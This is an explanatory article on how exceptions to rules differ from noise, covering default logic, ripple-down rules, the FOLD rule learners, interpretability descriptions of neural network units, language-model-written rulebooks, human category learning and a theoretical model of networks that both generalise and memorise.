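# Exceptions to Learned or Described Rules, and How to Detect Them

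## What is an exception to a rule, and how does it differ from noise?

A rule with exceptions is a general statement that is true of most cases it covers but false for some group of cases that a person could describe. The standard example is "birds fly", which is false for penguins. Logicians and linguists have studied such rules for decades, and machine-learning researchers have written programs that learn them from examples. Such rules also matter to interpretability research, which tries to explain what neural networks compute, because many of its explanations are short general statements of the same kind.

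*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of test functions for automated explanation tools, gives a simple example. A function takes the name of a country and returns its capital, but returns "undefined" if the country is in South America. South America has 12 of the world's roughly 195 countries, so the rule "it returns the capital" is right for about 183 of them, or 94%. The errors are all in South America, where the rule is wrong for every country.

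### Definitions

Call the function's actual behaviour f. A rule g is a short statement that predicts an output, or a yes or no, for every input in a stated domain. The failure set is the set of inputs on which the two differ:

F = {x : f(x) ≠ g(x)}

An exception is a describable subset S of the domain on which f reliably differs from g, meaning that the failure rate is high inside S and low outside it. For the capital function, the two rates are 1 and 0. In less clear cases, the cut-offs are a matter of judgement. The exception region is the set of inputs that the exception covers, and a default rule is a rule that applies unless a stated exception applies.

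How much an exception costs depends on how often inputs land in it. Let D be a probability distribution over the domain. The mass of the exception, m, is the probability that an input drawn from D falls in S, and the rule's overall error rate is

m × (failure rate inside S) + (1 − m) × (failure rate outside S).

If every country is equally likely, m is 12/195, about 6%. If we draw only from the 20 Spanish-speaking countries, m is 45%, since nine of them are in South America. If we draw only from members of the European Union, m is zero, and a tester would never see the function fail, however many queries they made. The function is the same in all three cases, so anyone who calls an exception rare needs to say which inputs it is rare among.

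The word "describable" needs a restriction, because otherwise any rule can be made true by excepting the cases where it fails. In *Know your exceptions*, a study of how formal logics treat exceptions, Sacco, Bozzato and Kutz (2024) give the degenerate example that carnivores eat meat, except those that do not. That sentence is true whatever carnivores eat, so it is uninformative. The description of S must therefore pick out inputs by their own properties, without mentioning whether the rule fails on them. This also rules out less obvious cases, such as the claim that the function returns each country's largest city, "except where the capital is some other city". If the function actually returns capitals, that exception only restates where the rule fails, and the rule should be replaced with a better one.

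### Noise

A faulty version of the function treats South American countries like all others, but each call has a 6% chance of returning "undefined" instead of the capital. The plain rule also scores 94% on this version, so accuracy alone doesn't distinguish the two functions. They differ in how much a better description could improve the score. Adding "except in South America" raises the rule's accuracy from 94% to 100% on the original function, but no clause about countries improves it on the faulty one.

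Noise consists of failures that follow no pattern expressible in the language used to describe inputs. Some noise comes from randomness, which repeating a query will usually reveal. For example, the answer for Peru might change over fifty calls. But noise can also be stable. If a programmer had chosen 12 countries at random and hard-coded "undefined" for them, each would fail on every call, and knowing eleven of them would not help anyone guess the twelfth.

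An exception needs a pattern in where the rule fails, but what happens there can be random. Schwettmann and colleagues built some numeric functions with random noise on every output, and others that behave normally except on one interval, where random values replace the function's own. That interval is an exception even though its outputs are unpredictable, because its two endpoints specify exactly where the rule fails.

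In *A New Algorithm to Automate Inductive Learning of Default Theories*, Shakerin, Salazar and Gupta (2017) require rule learners to distinguish exceptions from noisy data. Their algorithm does this by looking for patterns among the cases where a rule fails.

### Other failures that are not exceptions

A rule can be wrong. "The function returns the country's currency" fails on all 195 countries, so there is no region of low failure for an exception to stand out against. Sacco and colleagues classify clashes between a generalisation and a case by what is at fault. A counter-example shows that the generalisation is false, for instance if the rule is that people can reach the school only by bus or train, but Bob arrives by car. In an error, the case is faulty, as when the school has registered Alice under a wrong ID number. In an exception, both the generalisation and the case are correct. For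 example, students have no salary, but Eve is a PhD student with a bursary. Errors are easy to forget when testing software. If the answer key still lists Lagos as Nigeria's capital, the correct answer will be marked as a failure.

Their scheme deals with one individual at a time, so it gives no guidance on how many failures a generalisation can have and still hold. The two failure rates in the definition above provide that guidance.

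A rule can also be too narrow. "For African countries, the function returns the capital" makes 54 predictions, all correct. The function also returns Tokyo for Japan, but this doesn't contradict the rule, because Japan is outside its domain. Sacco and colleagues similarly note that a dog is not an exception to "birds fly", since nobody expected it to fly. A rule that is too narrow needs widening, whereas a rule with an unstated exception already covers too much.

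Some functions have no default. For example, a function might return the capital for countries from A to L and the currency for countries from M to Z, with roughly half the world's countries in each group. Either half could be called the exception to the other, but the label would add nothing to a description that has two branches. *EXPLORER* (2024), which presents an agent that learns rules while playing text games, requires that an exception always cover fewer examples than its default. For instance, the agent may learn that apples go in the fridge and then that rotten ones do not. This convention is workable, but it awkwardly makes the default depend on the sample. Among the Spanish-speaking countries, the capital function returns a capital for 11 and "undefined" for 9. If three of the 11 were removed, "undefined" would become the default.

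### Hard cases

A single irregular item can be an exception. *Forgetting Exceptions is Harmful in Language Learning* describes linguistic data as a core of regularities surrounded by sub-regularities and "(pockets of) exceptions". Among English past tenses, "sang" and "rang" belong to a small pocket, while "went" stands more or less alone. "Went" is perfectly reliable and can be described by naming the verb, so by the definition above it is an exception with one member. A single item is harder to classify when it has also been observed only once. *Heuristic Based Induction of Answer Set Programs* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2018) gives its learner some birds that fly, a penguin that does not, and a jet that flies, about which the program has no other information. The program classes the jet as noise and lists it by name in its answer. It is hard to see what else it could do with so little information.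 Repetition can show that a lone deviation is stable, but there are no other members on which to check a pattern.

An exception can have its own exceptions. If the capital function returns "undefined" for every South American country except Chile, for which it returns Santiago, then Chile follows the plain rule that the function returns the capital. South America is still an exception to that rule, with a failure rate of 11 in 12. But if the rule is amended to "the capital, but 'undefined' in South America", Chile becomes the only failure. Whether something is an exception therefore depends on the rule it is compared with. Shakerin and Gupta use a similar chain, in which birds fly, penguins do not, and an invented class of "super penguins" does.

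The 12 countries drawn at random are a problem for the definition, because a list of their names is a kind of description. But picking out 12 arbitrary countries from 195 takes about 62 bits of information, while naming one continent takes fewer than 3, and the list gives no basis for predictions about any country that is not on it. For an open-ended domain such as English text, the list might never end. Sacco and colleagues reject listing for this reason, since nobody can be sure of having thought of every case. It seems best to count a set that only a list can describe as noise, unless it is so small that listing it takes very few bits.

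Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation*, tested whether a short rule could describe which tokens (words or pieces of words) trigger a given part of a language model. For each part, they showed a second language model 30 tokens that trigger it and 30 that do not, matched for length, frequency and whether they are English words. They asked for a rule of at most 20 words or the answer "no clear pattern". A separate query then applied the rule to tokens held back from the first. Of the randomly chosen parts, 79% received a rule, but only 26% passed the held-out test. People and models can find a pattern in 30 examples of almost anything, so a description should count only if it works on cases its author has not seen.

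They also tried to describe leftovers, meaning the tokens that trigger one part but not another part that often responds with it. The resulting rules did no better than chance. A failure set is a similar leftover (what the rule covers, minus what behaves as predicted), so it may not have a description at all.

Whether a miss looks like an exception or noise also depends on what the observer knows. Zhang and colleagues found that the tokens missed by parts that respond to a given first letter are mostly non-English words. For example, the part for "b" misses Indonesian verbs that begin with *ber-*. An observer who knows some Indonesian would see an exception where one with only English categories would see noise.

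### What interpretability researchers describe

A description, or explanation, is a proposed rule, in words or code, for what a model or one of its parts does. Most work on descriptions concerns three kinds of object.

A unit is a part of a network that outputs a single number. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) counts any function of the network's inputs that does this, and the simplest example is a single neuron. Neurons are hard to describe because many respond to several unrelated concepts, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains.

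A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations, the numbers passing through one of the model's layers, by combining a few active parts, called latents, from a very large set. Training penalises reconstruction errors while keeping the number of active latents small. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) describes one with 16 million latents, trained on GPT-4's activations.

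A circuit is a subset of a model's components, and the connections between them, that is supposed to carry out one task. Researchers usually test it by disabling everything else and checking whether the model can still do the task. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) points out that the task is formally specified only by a dataset of examples, so the usual procedure cannot reveal whether the model handles some of those examples by a different mechanism.

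*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a tool for diagnosing bad explanations, also distinguishes exceptions from noise. It uses the label "noisy activation" for latents whose triggering examples have nothing coherent in common. It separately discusses latents that seem to track a concept but have "arbitrary exceptions", inputs on which a different latent becomes active instead. These exceptions may look patternless to someone who describes only the text, but quite orderly to someone who can also see the other latents' activations.

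### Precision and recall of a description

Suppose a latent is active on the name of every country outside South America and on nothing else. Someone describes it as "active on country names". Tested on 1,000 words, of which 195 are country names, the description gives these counts:

| | Latent active | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description marks the word | 183 | 12 |
| Description does not mark the word | 0 | 805 |

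A description's precision is the share of the inputs it marks that activate the unit, here 183/195, or 94%. Its recall is the share of the unit's activating inputs that it marks, here 183/183, or 100%. The missing clause about South America lowers precision but not recall. In a clean case like this one, precision is exactly 1 − m, where the mass m is measured over the inputs that the description marks. A description that is too narrow has lower recall instead. For example, "names of African countries" has a precision of 100% and a recall of 54/183, or about 30%.

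In a toy example from Oikarinen and colleagues, a neuron responds to the three pictures of pets in a set of six animal pictures. The explanation "animal" has a recall of 1 because all three pictures that the neuron responds to show animals. Its precision is 0.5 because the neuron responds to three of the six animal pictures.

Much of the literature on sparse autoencoders swaps the names *precision* and *recall* because it treats the latent as a classifier and the concept as the correct answer. The share of country names on which the latent is active is then the latent's recall. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, say a latent has a "hole in its recall" when it is silent on inputs where it should be active, and Zhang and colleagues use the same convention. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) gives a recall of 70% for a latent that is active on 7 of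 10 words starting with S. That 70% is the precision of the description "starts with S".

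## How are rules with exceptions written down and learned from examples?

In ordinary logic, "all birds fly", "penguins are birds" and "penguins do not fly" contradict each other if any penguin exists, and any conclusion follows from a contradiction. Writing the exceptions into the rule, so that all birds fly unless they are penguins, ostriches and so on, avoids this contradiction, but nobody could finish the list, which would also need dead birds, birds with clipped wings and birds covered in oil. Even a finished list would be hard to use, because someone who knew only that Tweety is a bird would have to rule out every exception before concluding that Tweety flies.

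People who hear that Tweety is a bird assume that Tweety flies, and change their minds if they hear that Tweety is a penguin. Classical logic cannot represent this, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove them. Logicians call this property monotonicity and have built several non-monotonic logics that lack it.

### Defaults and abnormality

One of the best known is Raymond Reiter's default logic, from 1980. It adds inference rules called defaults, which Wang and Gupta (2021), in *FOLD-R++*, write in the form

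A : M B / C

where M stands for "it is consistent to believe". The default allows the conclusion C if A holds and nothing that the reasoner already believes rules out B. For birds, it is

bird(X) : M flies(X) / flies(X)

Suppose the default is that a bird flies unless something rules it out. Nothing rules out a condor's flying, so we conclude that it flies. The known fact that penguins do not fly blocks this conclusion for a penguin, even though the default has no clause about penguins.

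Two defaults can conflict. Suppose Quakers are pacifists by default and Republicans are non-pacifists by default. Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican, and whichever default a reasoner applies first blocks the other. Default logic accepts either result. One way to choose between them is to give some defaults priority, usually the more specific ones. If "birds fly" and "penguins do not fly" are both defaults, the penguin default takes priority because every penguin is a bird. Specificity does not resolve the Nixon conflict, since neither group contains the other.

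Programs that learn rules mostly use a simpler notation, the logic program:

```
flies(X) if bird(X) and not ab(X)
ab(X)    if penguin(X)
```

Here "ab" is short for "abnormal". The device comes from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who proposed that a reasoner should treat as few things as possible as abnormal. In these programs, "not" means negation as failure, so "not ab(X)" holds whenever the program cannot prove ab(X). To make ostriches an exception, a programmer adds the line "ab(X) if ostrich(X)" without changing the default.

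Exceptions to exceptions need a second abnormality predicate. The version of the capital function that returns "undefined" for every South American country except Chile comes out as

```
returns_capital(X) if country(X) and not ab1(X)
ab1(X)             if south_american(X) and not ab2(X)
ab2(X)             if chile(X)
```

With one predicate for both levels, Peru would be abnormal exactly if it was not abnormal, and the program would have no consistent reading.

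Negation as failure makes these rules usable on partial information, but the program gives no warning when missing information leads to a wrong result. If a database lists a penguin only as a bird, the program derives that it flies, just as it would for a robin.

### Ripple-down rules

Exceptions made early expert systems hard to maintain. Garvan ES-1, a program that interpreted thyroid tests, went into routine use in 1984 and grew to about 650 rules covering 60 diagnoses. Its rules interacted, so correcting one could disrupt others. In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton describe the alternative that Compton had developed with a colleague, in which an expert attaches an exception to a faulty rule instead of editing it.

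A set of ripple-down rules forms a tree. The root rule applies to every case and gives a default conclusion, such as "no thyroid disorder". Every other rule has conditions and a conclusion. If a rule's conditions hold, the program follows its "except" branch to look for a more specific rule. If they don't, it follows the "if not" branch. The program's final conclusion comes from the last rule whose conditions held.

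*Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research* (Richards, 2009) illustrates how such a tree grows. Suppose the tree already contains the rule that an animal that croaks is a frog, and the program has stored the frog that prompted this rule. The program then classifies a croaking toad as a frog. The expert enters the right answer and looks for a difference between the toad and the stored frog. The toad's record includes black spots and short back legs, and the frog's includes neither. If the expert picks the legs, the frog rule gains an exception that classifies a croaking animal as a toad if its back legs are short. The stored frog is still classified as a frog because its record doesn't include short back legs.

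The new branch can change the conclusion only for cases that previously ended at the frog rule, so the expert can ignore the rest of the tree. But checking the branch against the stored case can miss mistakes. If some frogs have short back legs and nobody has entered one yet, the program will now call them toads.

The stored case also leaves the expert many ways to state the exception. In a thyroid example from Gaines and Compton, the new patient differed from the stored one in three recorded attributes: whether the patient was sick, whether an "ovulatory" flag was set, and whether a borderline hormone reading was high. Any of these, or any combination, would have separated the two patients. The expert relied on medical knowledge to choose "sick", since nothing in the two records made it a better choice than the others.

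When Compton's team rebuilt Garvan ES-1 with this method, they could add about ten rules an hour, up from about two a day when they edited rules directly. Richards reports that by 2009 a commercial descendant had processed about 30 million patient reports for 14 pathology laboratories, and that experts took about a minute to add a rule, even in systems with thousands of rules. In the studies Richards reviews, chains of exceptions were usually two or three rules deep.

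### Learning the tree automatically

Gaines and Compton's program Induct builds such a tree from a table of cases whose diagnoses are known. It takes the most common diagnosis as its target, starts with a rule that has no conditions, and adds one condition at a time. To find exceptions, it then calls itself on the cases where the new rule applies but gives the wrong diagnosis. It also calls itself on the cases that the rule does not cover.

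To choose conditions, Induct asks how easily a random selection could have done as well. Suppose that a share p of the cases have the target diagnosis, and that the rule selects s cases, of which c are correct. The probability that s random picks would include at least c correct ones is

r = Σ C(s, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ˢ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = c to i = s

and the program prefers the condition with the lowest r. For the original capital function, the share of countries that return "undefined" is 12/195, or about 0.062. The condition "in South America" selects 12 countries, all of them correct, so r is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁵. A condition that selects only Peru has an r of 0.062, which would fail a 5% significance test. If it also caught one more failing country, r would drop to 0.4%. These figures flatter the rule somewhat, because they assume a condition chosen in advance, whereas Induct tries every condition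 available and keeps the best.

A set of rules that allows exceptions is often shorter than one that doesn't. For a dataset of 24 cases about which contact lenses suit a patient, a standard solution has nine rules with 25 conditions in total, while Induct's has five rules with eight conditions. Induct's default is "no lenses". An exception gives soft lenses to patients with normal tear production and no astigmatism, and an exception to that exception gives no lenses to those who are older and short-sighted.

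The larger test used 9,514 cases from the Garvan system. Three methods worked from the first 8,000, and the remaining 1,514 served as a test:

| Method | Rules | Errors on test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Ripple-down rules written by hand | 550 | 2.8% |
| ID3, a decision-tree learner | 502 | 2.71% |
| Induct | 195 | 2.31% |

Accuracy differed little, with about 42 errors for the hand-written rules and 35 for Induct. Induct produced far fewer rules, but that overstates its advantage because its rules have more conditions each. Trained on all 9,514 cases, it needed 478 conditions, compared with 731 in the hand-written set. The comparison was also somewhat unfair to the expert, who wrote each rule in response to a single error, while Induct could analyse all the cases at once.

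Gaines and Compton then divided a larger set of 43,472 cases, spanning about ten years, into eight consecutive blocks and trained Induct on each. The resulting rules made errors on 0.5% to 1.6% of their own block and on 3.8% to 8.2% of the next one. On more distant blocks the error rate reached 30%, partly because the hospital changed its procedures around 1984. An exception learned from one period's cases may not hold for cases from another period.

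### FOLD, step by step

FOLD (First Order Learner of Default) learns logic programs with abnormality predicates. Shakerin and colleagues built it to fix a fault in an older program, FOIL. In their example, Tweety and Et are birds that fly, Polly is a penguin, and Kitty is a cat. The background knowledge includes the fact that penguins are birds. From this, FOIL learns that anything flies if it is neither a cat nor a penguin. This rule is correct for all four animals, but it also implies that tables fly.

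FOLD avoids this by allowing only positive conditions in the default. It scores a candidate condition by its information gain,

t × [log₂(p₁ / (p₁ + n₁)) − log₂(p₀ / (p₀ + n₀))]

where p₀ and n₀ are the numbers of positive and negative examples that the rule covers before adding the condition, p₁ and n₁ are the numbers afterwards, and t is the number of positive examples that it keeps. On the four animals, FOLD proceeds as follows.

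1. It starts with "everything flies", which covers two flyers and two non-flyers. Adding "bird" keeps both flyers and drops Kitty, for a gain of 2 × [log₂(2/3) − log₂(1/2)], or 0.83. "Penguin" and "cat" keep no flyers, so they gain nothing. The rule becomes "birds fly".
2. The rule still covers Polly. No further positive condition has any gain, so the default is finished, and Polly must be either an exception or noise.
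3. FOLD swaps the labels. Polly is now the positive example, Tweety and Et are the negative ones, and the program calls itself on these three. "Penguin" covers Polly and neither of the others, with a gain of 1.58.
4. It invents a predicate, ab0, to hold the result, and attaches "not ab0(X)" to the default.

The output is the same as the hand-written program above: birds fly unless abnormal, and penguins are abnormal. If the penguin rule had exceptions, the learning program could swap the labels again to look for them.

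FOLD does not always need to nest exceptions. Given "super penguins" that fly, it adds a separate rule that super penguins fly. One successful rule is enough to prove a conclusion in a logic program, so the new rule overrides the penguin exception. FOLD did learn nested exceptions from a dataset on poisonous mushrooms. Under one of its rules, a mushroom with narrow gills is poisonous unless the gills are crowded, but a mushroom with narrow, crowded gills is still poisonous if its stalk widens. Shakerin and colleagues contrast their four rules for "poisonous" with the nine that other systems need. They leave out five clauses that define the exceptions, so the full program also has nine rules, though it is still shorter, with 12 conditions against 18.

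Shakerin and colleagues prove that FOLD always terminates and that its rules cover every positive training example and no negative one. These guarantees apply only to the training examples, and a bare list of the positive examples would also meet them. An earlier method, published by Yannis Dimopoulos and Antonis Kakas in 1995, also learns exceptions from patterns in the negative examples, but it resolves conflicts by ranking the rules instead of using negation as failure. Dimopoulos and Kakas proved that it converges asymptotically to the concept itself, but their proof doesn't establish how many examples the method needs before it finds a rare exception.

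### Testing the criterion for noise

FOLD treats a rule's failure as noise if no condition in its vocabulary separates that case from the rule's successes, which is why it listed the jet by name. With this criterion, FOLD can misclassify a real exception as noise, or noise as a real exception.

If the animal data had no "penguin" predicate, Polly would be recorded only as a bird. Nothing would distinguish her from Tweety and Et, and a real exception would look like noise. Because its rules may not cover any negative example, FOLD would drop the rule "birds fly" and list the flyers by name. A new robin would not be on the list, so the program would not predict that it flies.

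Gaines and Compton note that when two patients have identical records but different diagnoses, a human expert can respond by recording a new attribute. A program that learns from a fixed table cannot do this, so if it finds "no pattern", that can only mean there is no pattern in the columns it has.

A large vocabulary causes the opposite error. If ten birds are each described by 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features set by coin flips, and one bird is recorded as flightless only because of a typing mistake, the chance that a given feature is true of that bird and false of the other nine is 1 in 1,024. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 features does so is 62%. If an exception may combine two features, there are about 500,000 pairs, and on average more than 9,000 of them are true of the mistyped bird alone. FOLD would accept any of these as an exception. The penguin exception has no better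 statistical support, since it rests on one bird, Polly. It looks convincing because readers already know about penguins.

### Tolerating some failures

Learners can reduce the second error by accepting rules that are sometimes wrong, as Induct does with its significance threshold. Gaines and Compton set the threshold at 1% on an artificial dataset with 10% wrong answers, and Induct recovered the four rules that had generated the data. On the thyroid data, the best trade-off between accuracy and size came at 37.5%, meaning that Induct kept conditions even when the improvement had a more than one in three chance of being luck. Lowering the threshold discards more noise but also more small exceptions. The right setting depends on how noisy the data are, which is not known in advance.

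FOLD-R++, Wang and Gupta's successor to FOLD, has a parameter called the exception ratio, which limits how many failures a default can have relative to its successes. The program adds conditions to a default until it meets this limit, then looks for exceptions among the remaining failures. In the experiments the ratio was 0.5, so when the search for exceptions began, a default could be wrong for up to a third of the training cases it covered. If no rule catches the failures that remain, the program leaves them as errors instead of listing them.

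Wang and Gupta's main example uses census records of 32,561 people to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. With the ratio at zero, FOLD-R++ took about ten minutes and produced hundreds of rules. At 0.5, it took about ten seconds and produced 13. Its predecessor FOLD-R, which tolerates no failures, averaged 596 rules and classified 77% of the people held back for testing correctly. FOLD-R++ averaged 17 rules and classified 84% correctly. About three-quarters of the people in the data earn less than the cut-off, so FOLD-R did barely better than giving the same answer for everyone, and most of its rules had probably fitted noise. The ratio may not explain all of the improvement, because FOLD-R++ also allows negated conditions in its defaults.

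Some of the 13 rules look like noise too. In one, unmarried people earn $50,000 or less, except those with capital gains above $6,849. That exception has three exceptions of its own. One is for people aged 20 or under, which seems reasonable. Another is for people with capital gains between $27,828 and $34,095, and it is hard to see why they should earn less than people with gains just above or below that range.

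Repeating the training on different samples is a simple way to find exceptions that are accidents of the sample. Wielinga and Heyninck (2025), in *Interpretable Hybrid Machine Learning Models Using FOLD-R++ and Answer Set Programming*, trained FOLD-R++ on ten random splits of each of five medical datasets, and the rules varied between splits. An exception that appears in only one of the ten splits is probably such an accident.

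Hervé Déjean's ALLiS learns linguistic structures from annotated text, which contains a lot of noise as well as genuine linguistic exceptions. Déjean added a refinement step that learns exceptions to the system's rules, and found that it improved the results.

### Abnormality as a reusable category

FOLD creates its abnormality predicates while it learns. Khan and Belle showed in *Abnormal Predicates* (2025) that one can also add them afterwards, using an existing rule learner without changing it. The learner first produces a rule that names every exception, such as "X flies if X is a bird and not a penguin, an ostrich or a dodo". The program then gives the penguins, ostriches and dodos in the data a new label, "ab_bird", and runs the learner again, which produces the rule "X flies if X is a bird and not an ab_bird".

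On its own, this shorter rule is almost as empty as the claim that carnivores eat meat except those that do not. It gets its content from the accompanying information about which kinds of bird are abnormal. Without that information, the program could not classify a penguin that was missing from its data.

The label can help in learning other rules. In Khan and Belle's invented data, ostriches, dodos and kiwis come from Australia, while penguins come from neither Australia nor England. With the label, the learner defined "Australian" as "an ab_bird that is not a penguin", rather than as a bird that is none of five named species. Learning in two stages did not always save time. It took about 20 seconds for "Australian" in one trial, against about 9 for the ordinary learner, and under 4 seconds for "English", against about 6.

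To get the long first rule, Khan and Belle had to switch off the learner's significance test, which normally removes conditions that contribute little. They acknowledge that the method assumes complete and correct data. If the data contained errors, the first rule could include many accidental exceptions, and the second stage would put them all under one label.

They also found an ambiguity that more data of the same kind would not remove. If every bird in the data is alive, the penguins could be exceptions to "birds fly" or to "living things fly", and the data give the program no basis for choosing between "ab_bird" and "ab_alive". Adding one dead bird would separate the two categories, but someone has to think to include it.

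### Exceptions written by language models

All of these programs choose from a fixed list of conditions. Language models can instead write exceptions in ordinary English. *Structured Prompt Optimization Advances Globally and Locally Interpretable Learning from Complex Text* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses them to learn a rulebook for classifying long documents. Each rule has a label, a description of when it applies, a list of exceptions and some examples.

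The procedure starts with an empty rulebook and works through 180 labelled texts in batches of 30. One language model applies each rule separately to each text. If a rule applies and gives the wrong label, a second model reads the text and proposes exceptions. Another call then rewrites the rule to include them, with instructions to keep the original description and existing exceptions. If no rule applies and the default label is wrong, the models write a new rule instead. Old and revised rules go into a pool. After each batch, a search picks the set of at most eight rules with the highest score on 400 other texts, after subtracting a small penalty for each rule. When rules with different labels apply to the same text, a fixed ranking of the labels determines which one is used.

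The method used by Zhou and colleagues resembles ripple-down rules, but a model takes the expert's place. In both, a single misclassified text can prompt an exception. The expert checks a new branch against one stored case, while Zhou and colleagues test the revised rule on 400, and the search can return to the old version if the revision does worse.

One of the learned rules predicts that a patient will return to hospital if they go home with active cancer or transplant disease. Its exceptions include patients whose cancer is stable and patients on planned maintenance treatment. When GPT-4.1-mini applied the rules, the rulebook raised the macro-F1 score from 0.517 to 0.597 on hospital readmissions and from 0.743 to 0.790 on contracts, but made almost no difference on predicting which papers a conference would accept (0.789 to 0.795). Macro-F1 combines precision and recall for each class,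 then averages over the classes. With a much smaller model, the rulebook raised the score on readmissions and lowered it on the other two tasks. These results compare having a rulebook with having none, so they do not show how much the exceptions contributed.

FOLD's criterion for noise is of little use here because almost any document has some peculiarity that can be described in English. The 400 held-back texts are the main protection against accidental exceptions. The penalty does not help because it counts only rules, so a rule can have any number of exceptions without increasing the penalty.

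One rule in the rulebook for conference papers predicts rejection when the reviews contain criticisms such as limited novelty, with five exceptions. One exception applies when a reviewer explicitly recommends acceptance, which is easy to check. Another applies when the praise outweighs the concerns, and deciding that is most of the original task. Zhou and colleagues point out that the rule's model-generated name, "Positive-leaning Mixed Reviews Override Critique", describes the exceptions and not the papers it predicts will be rejected.

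## How do people and neural networks hold a rule and its exceptions at once?

Rule learners such as FOLD write a default and its exceptions on separate lines, so a reader can inspect each one. A neural network instead has weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and the same weights can contribute to both regular and irregular answers. Psychologists can't read rules directly from a human brain either, so they infer them from people's mistakes.

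### Rules and exceptions in people

Heffernan, Schlichting and Mack (2021), in *Learning exceptions to the rule in human and model via hippocampal encoding*, asked people whether cartoon flowers preferred sun or shade. Three features mattered, each with two possible values, and the typical sun flower differed from the typical shade flower in all three. The rule was that a flower belonged to the category whose typical flower it resembled more. This held for six of the eight combinations of features, but each category also had one exception that looked more like the other category's typical flower.

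Participants learned by trial and error over three blocks of 48 trials, then took a test without feedback. One group saw exceptions from the start, while the other saw none until the second block. Based on the fitted estimates, test accuracy on exceptions was about 53% for the first group, which is no better than chance, and 68% for the second. Both groups correctly classified over 70% of the ordinary rule-following flowers and about 90% of the prototypes.

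At test, the delay improved accuracy on only one of the two exceptions. The other happened to resemble its own category in a fourth, irrelevant feature, and both groups did well on it. On the harder exception, accuracy was about 31% in the early group and 70% in the delayed group. Guessing would give 50%, so 31% suggests that the early group was applying the rule where it didn't hold.

*Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar effect with cartoon insects. One feature, such as wing shape, gave the right answer for six of the eight insects. When the proportion of exceptions stayed constant, 44% of participants ended up using the rule with its exceptions, and 30% used the rule alone. When exceptions started at zero and gradually became more common, the figures were 65% and 22%. When exceptions were common at first and then disappeared,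 the figures were 19% and 57%.

Rubruck and colleagues also trained a small neural network on each participant's exact sequence of trials. After 48 trials, the network's hidden layer (the units between input and output) arranged the insects almost entirely along one line, from "good" to "bad", which captured the rule but put the exceptions on the wrong sides. With more training, the network learned the exceptions by adding a second direction, along which the two exceptions moved apart. Networks whose hidden layers used more dimensions by the end of training tended to do better on exceptions, with a correlation of 0.70.

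It is harder to say what happens in people. In *Complementary white matter networks support flexible concept learning*, Gumus, Alizadeh Saghati and Mack (2026) scanned 38 people who had learned a similar flower task. Their accuracy was 68% on rule-following flowers and 48% on exceptions. Accuracy on the two types correlated with the condition of largely different sets of white-matter tracts, the brain's long-distance wiring, though the sets shared three tracts. This shows which connections vary with people's skill at exceptions, but not where the brain stores the exceptions.

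### The Rules-and-Facts model

Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, asked when a single network can learn a rule and also remember arbitrary departures from it. Their setting is simple enough to solve exactly. Each input x is a list of d random numbers, and a hidden list of weights w* defines the rule:

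y = sign(w* · x)

The label is +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 if it is negative. A training example gets this label with probability 1 − ε. Otherwise, its label is set by a coin flip, and Farné and colleagues call the example a fact. Half the coin flips match the rule by chance, so if ε is 20%, only 10% of the labels contradict it. The learner receives n examples and their labels, without any indication of which examples are facts.

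Farné and colleagues point out that, to the learner, the facts are label noise. Their setup differs from most work on noisy labels in scoring the learner with two error rates. The generalisation error is the share of new inputs on which the learner disagrees with the rule. The memorisation error is the share of facts for which the learner fails to return the label it saw in training. In most work on noisy labels, only generalisation counts, so a learner could ideally ignore the coin-flip labels. Here, a learner that did so would get half the facts wrong.

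If n and d grow while their ratio stays fixed, both errors settle to values that a small set of equations determines. The generalisation error is

arccos(r) / π

where r is the correlation between the learner's output, before taking its sign, and the rule's weighted sum. A correlation of 1 gives no errors, a correlation of 0 gives 50%, and a correlation of 0.8 gives about 20%.

A learner that is only a weighted sum cannot fit both the rule and the facts. With exactly the right weights for the rule, it follows the rule everywhere and gets half the facts wrong. Adjusting the weights to fit the facts makes it get the rule wrong. Regularisation, a penalty on large weights, can reduce one error at the expense of the other, but no setting of the penalty makes both low.

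A larger learner can avoid this conflict. Farné and colleagues pass the input through a wide layer of fixed random units and train only the output weights. As the layer gets very wide, its behaviour depends on only two properties of the units: the strength of the linear part of their response, μ₁, and the strength of the nonlinear remainder, μ⋆. The linear part learns the rule, which is also linear. The nonlinear part can store facts because two long lists of random numbers are almost always nearly perpendicular, so a nonlinear adjustment for one training example barely affects the output for any other. If μ⋆ is above zero and the penalty is close to zero, the learner memorises every fact, however many there are.

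Memorising everything can still make the learner worse at the rule. For a learner trained to minimise squared error, Farné and colleagues derive the balance at which this cost disappears:

μ⋆² / μ₁² = π / (2(1 − ε)²) − 1

The right-hand side is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 5.3 when half are, so more facts require a stronger nonlinear part. If the nonlinear part is weaker than this, the learner needs a positive penalty to generalise as well as it can, and the penalty makes it forget some facts. If the nonlinear part is stronger, the learner remembers every fact but does worse on the rule. At the balance point, the learner both remembers every fact and reaches the lowest generalisation error possible for this family of learners. With the hinge loss, another common training objective, no setting achieves both exactly.

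The lowest available error can still be high. With 10% facts and about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, it is 20.8%, while the best possible method would reach 20.1%. That gap widens with more data because these learners need about four times as many examples to halve their error, compared with about twice as many for the best method.

A narrow layer can't memorise all the facts, whatever the regularisation penalty. Widening it provides the capacity, and the penalty then determines how much of that capacity is used to memorise facts.

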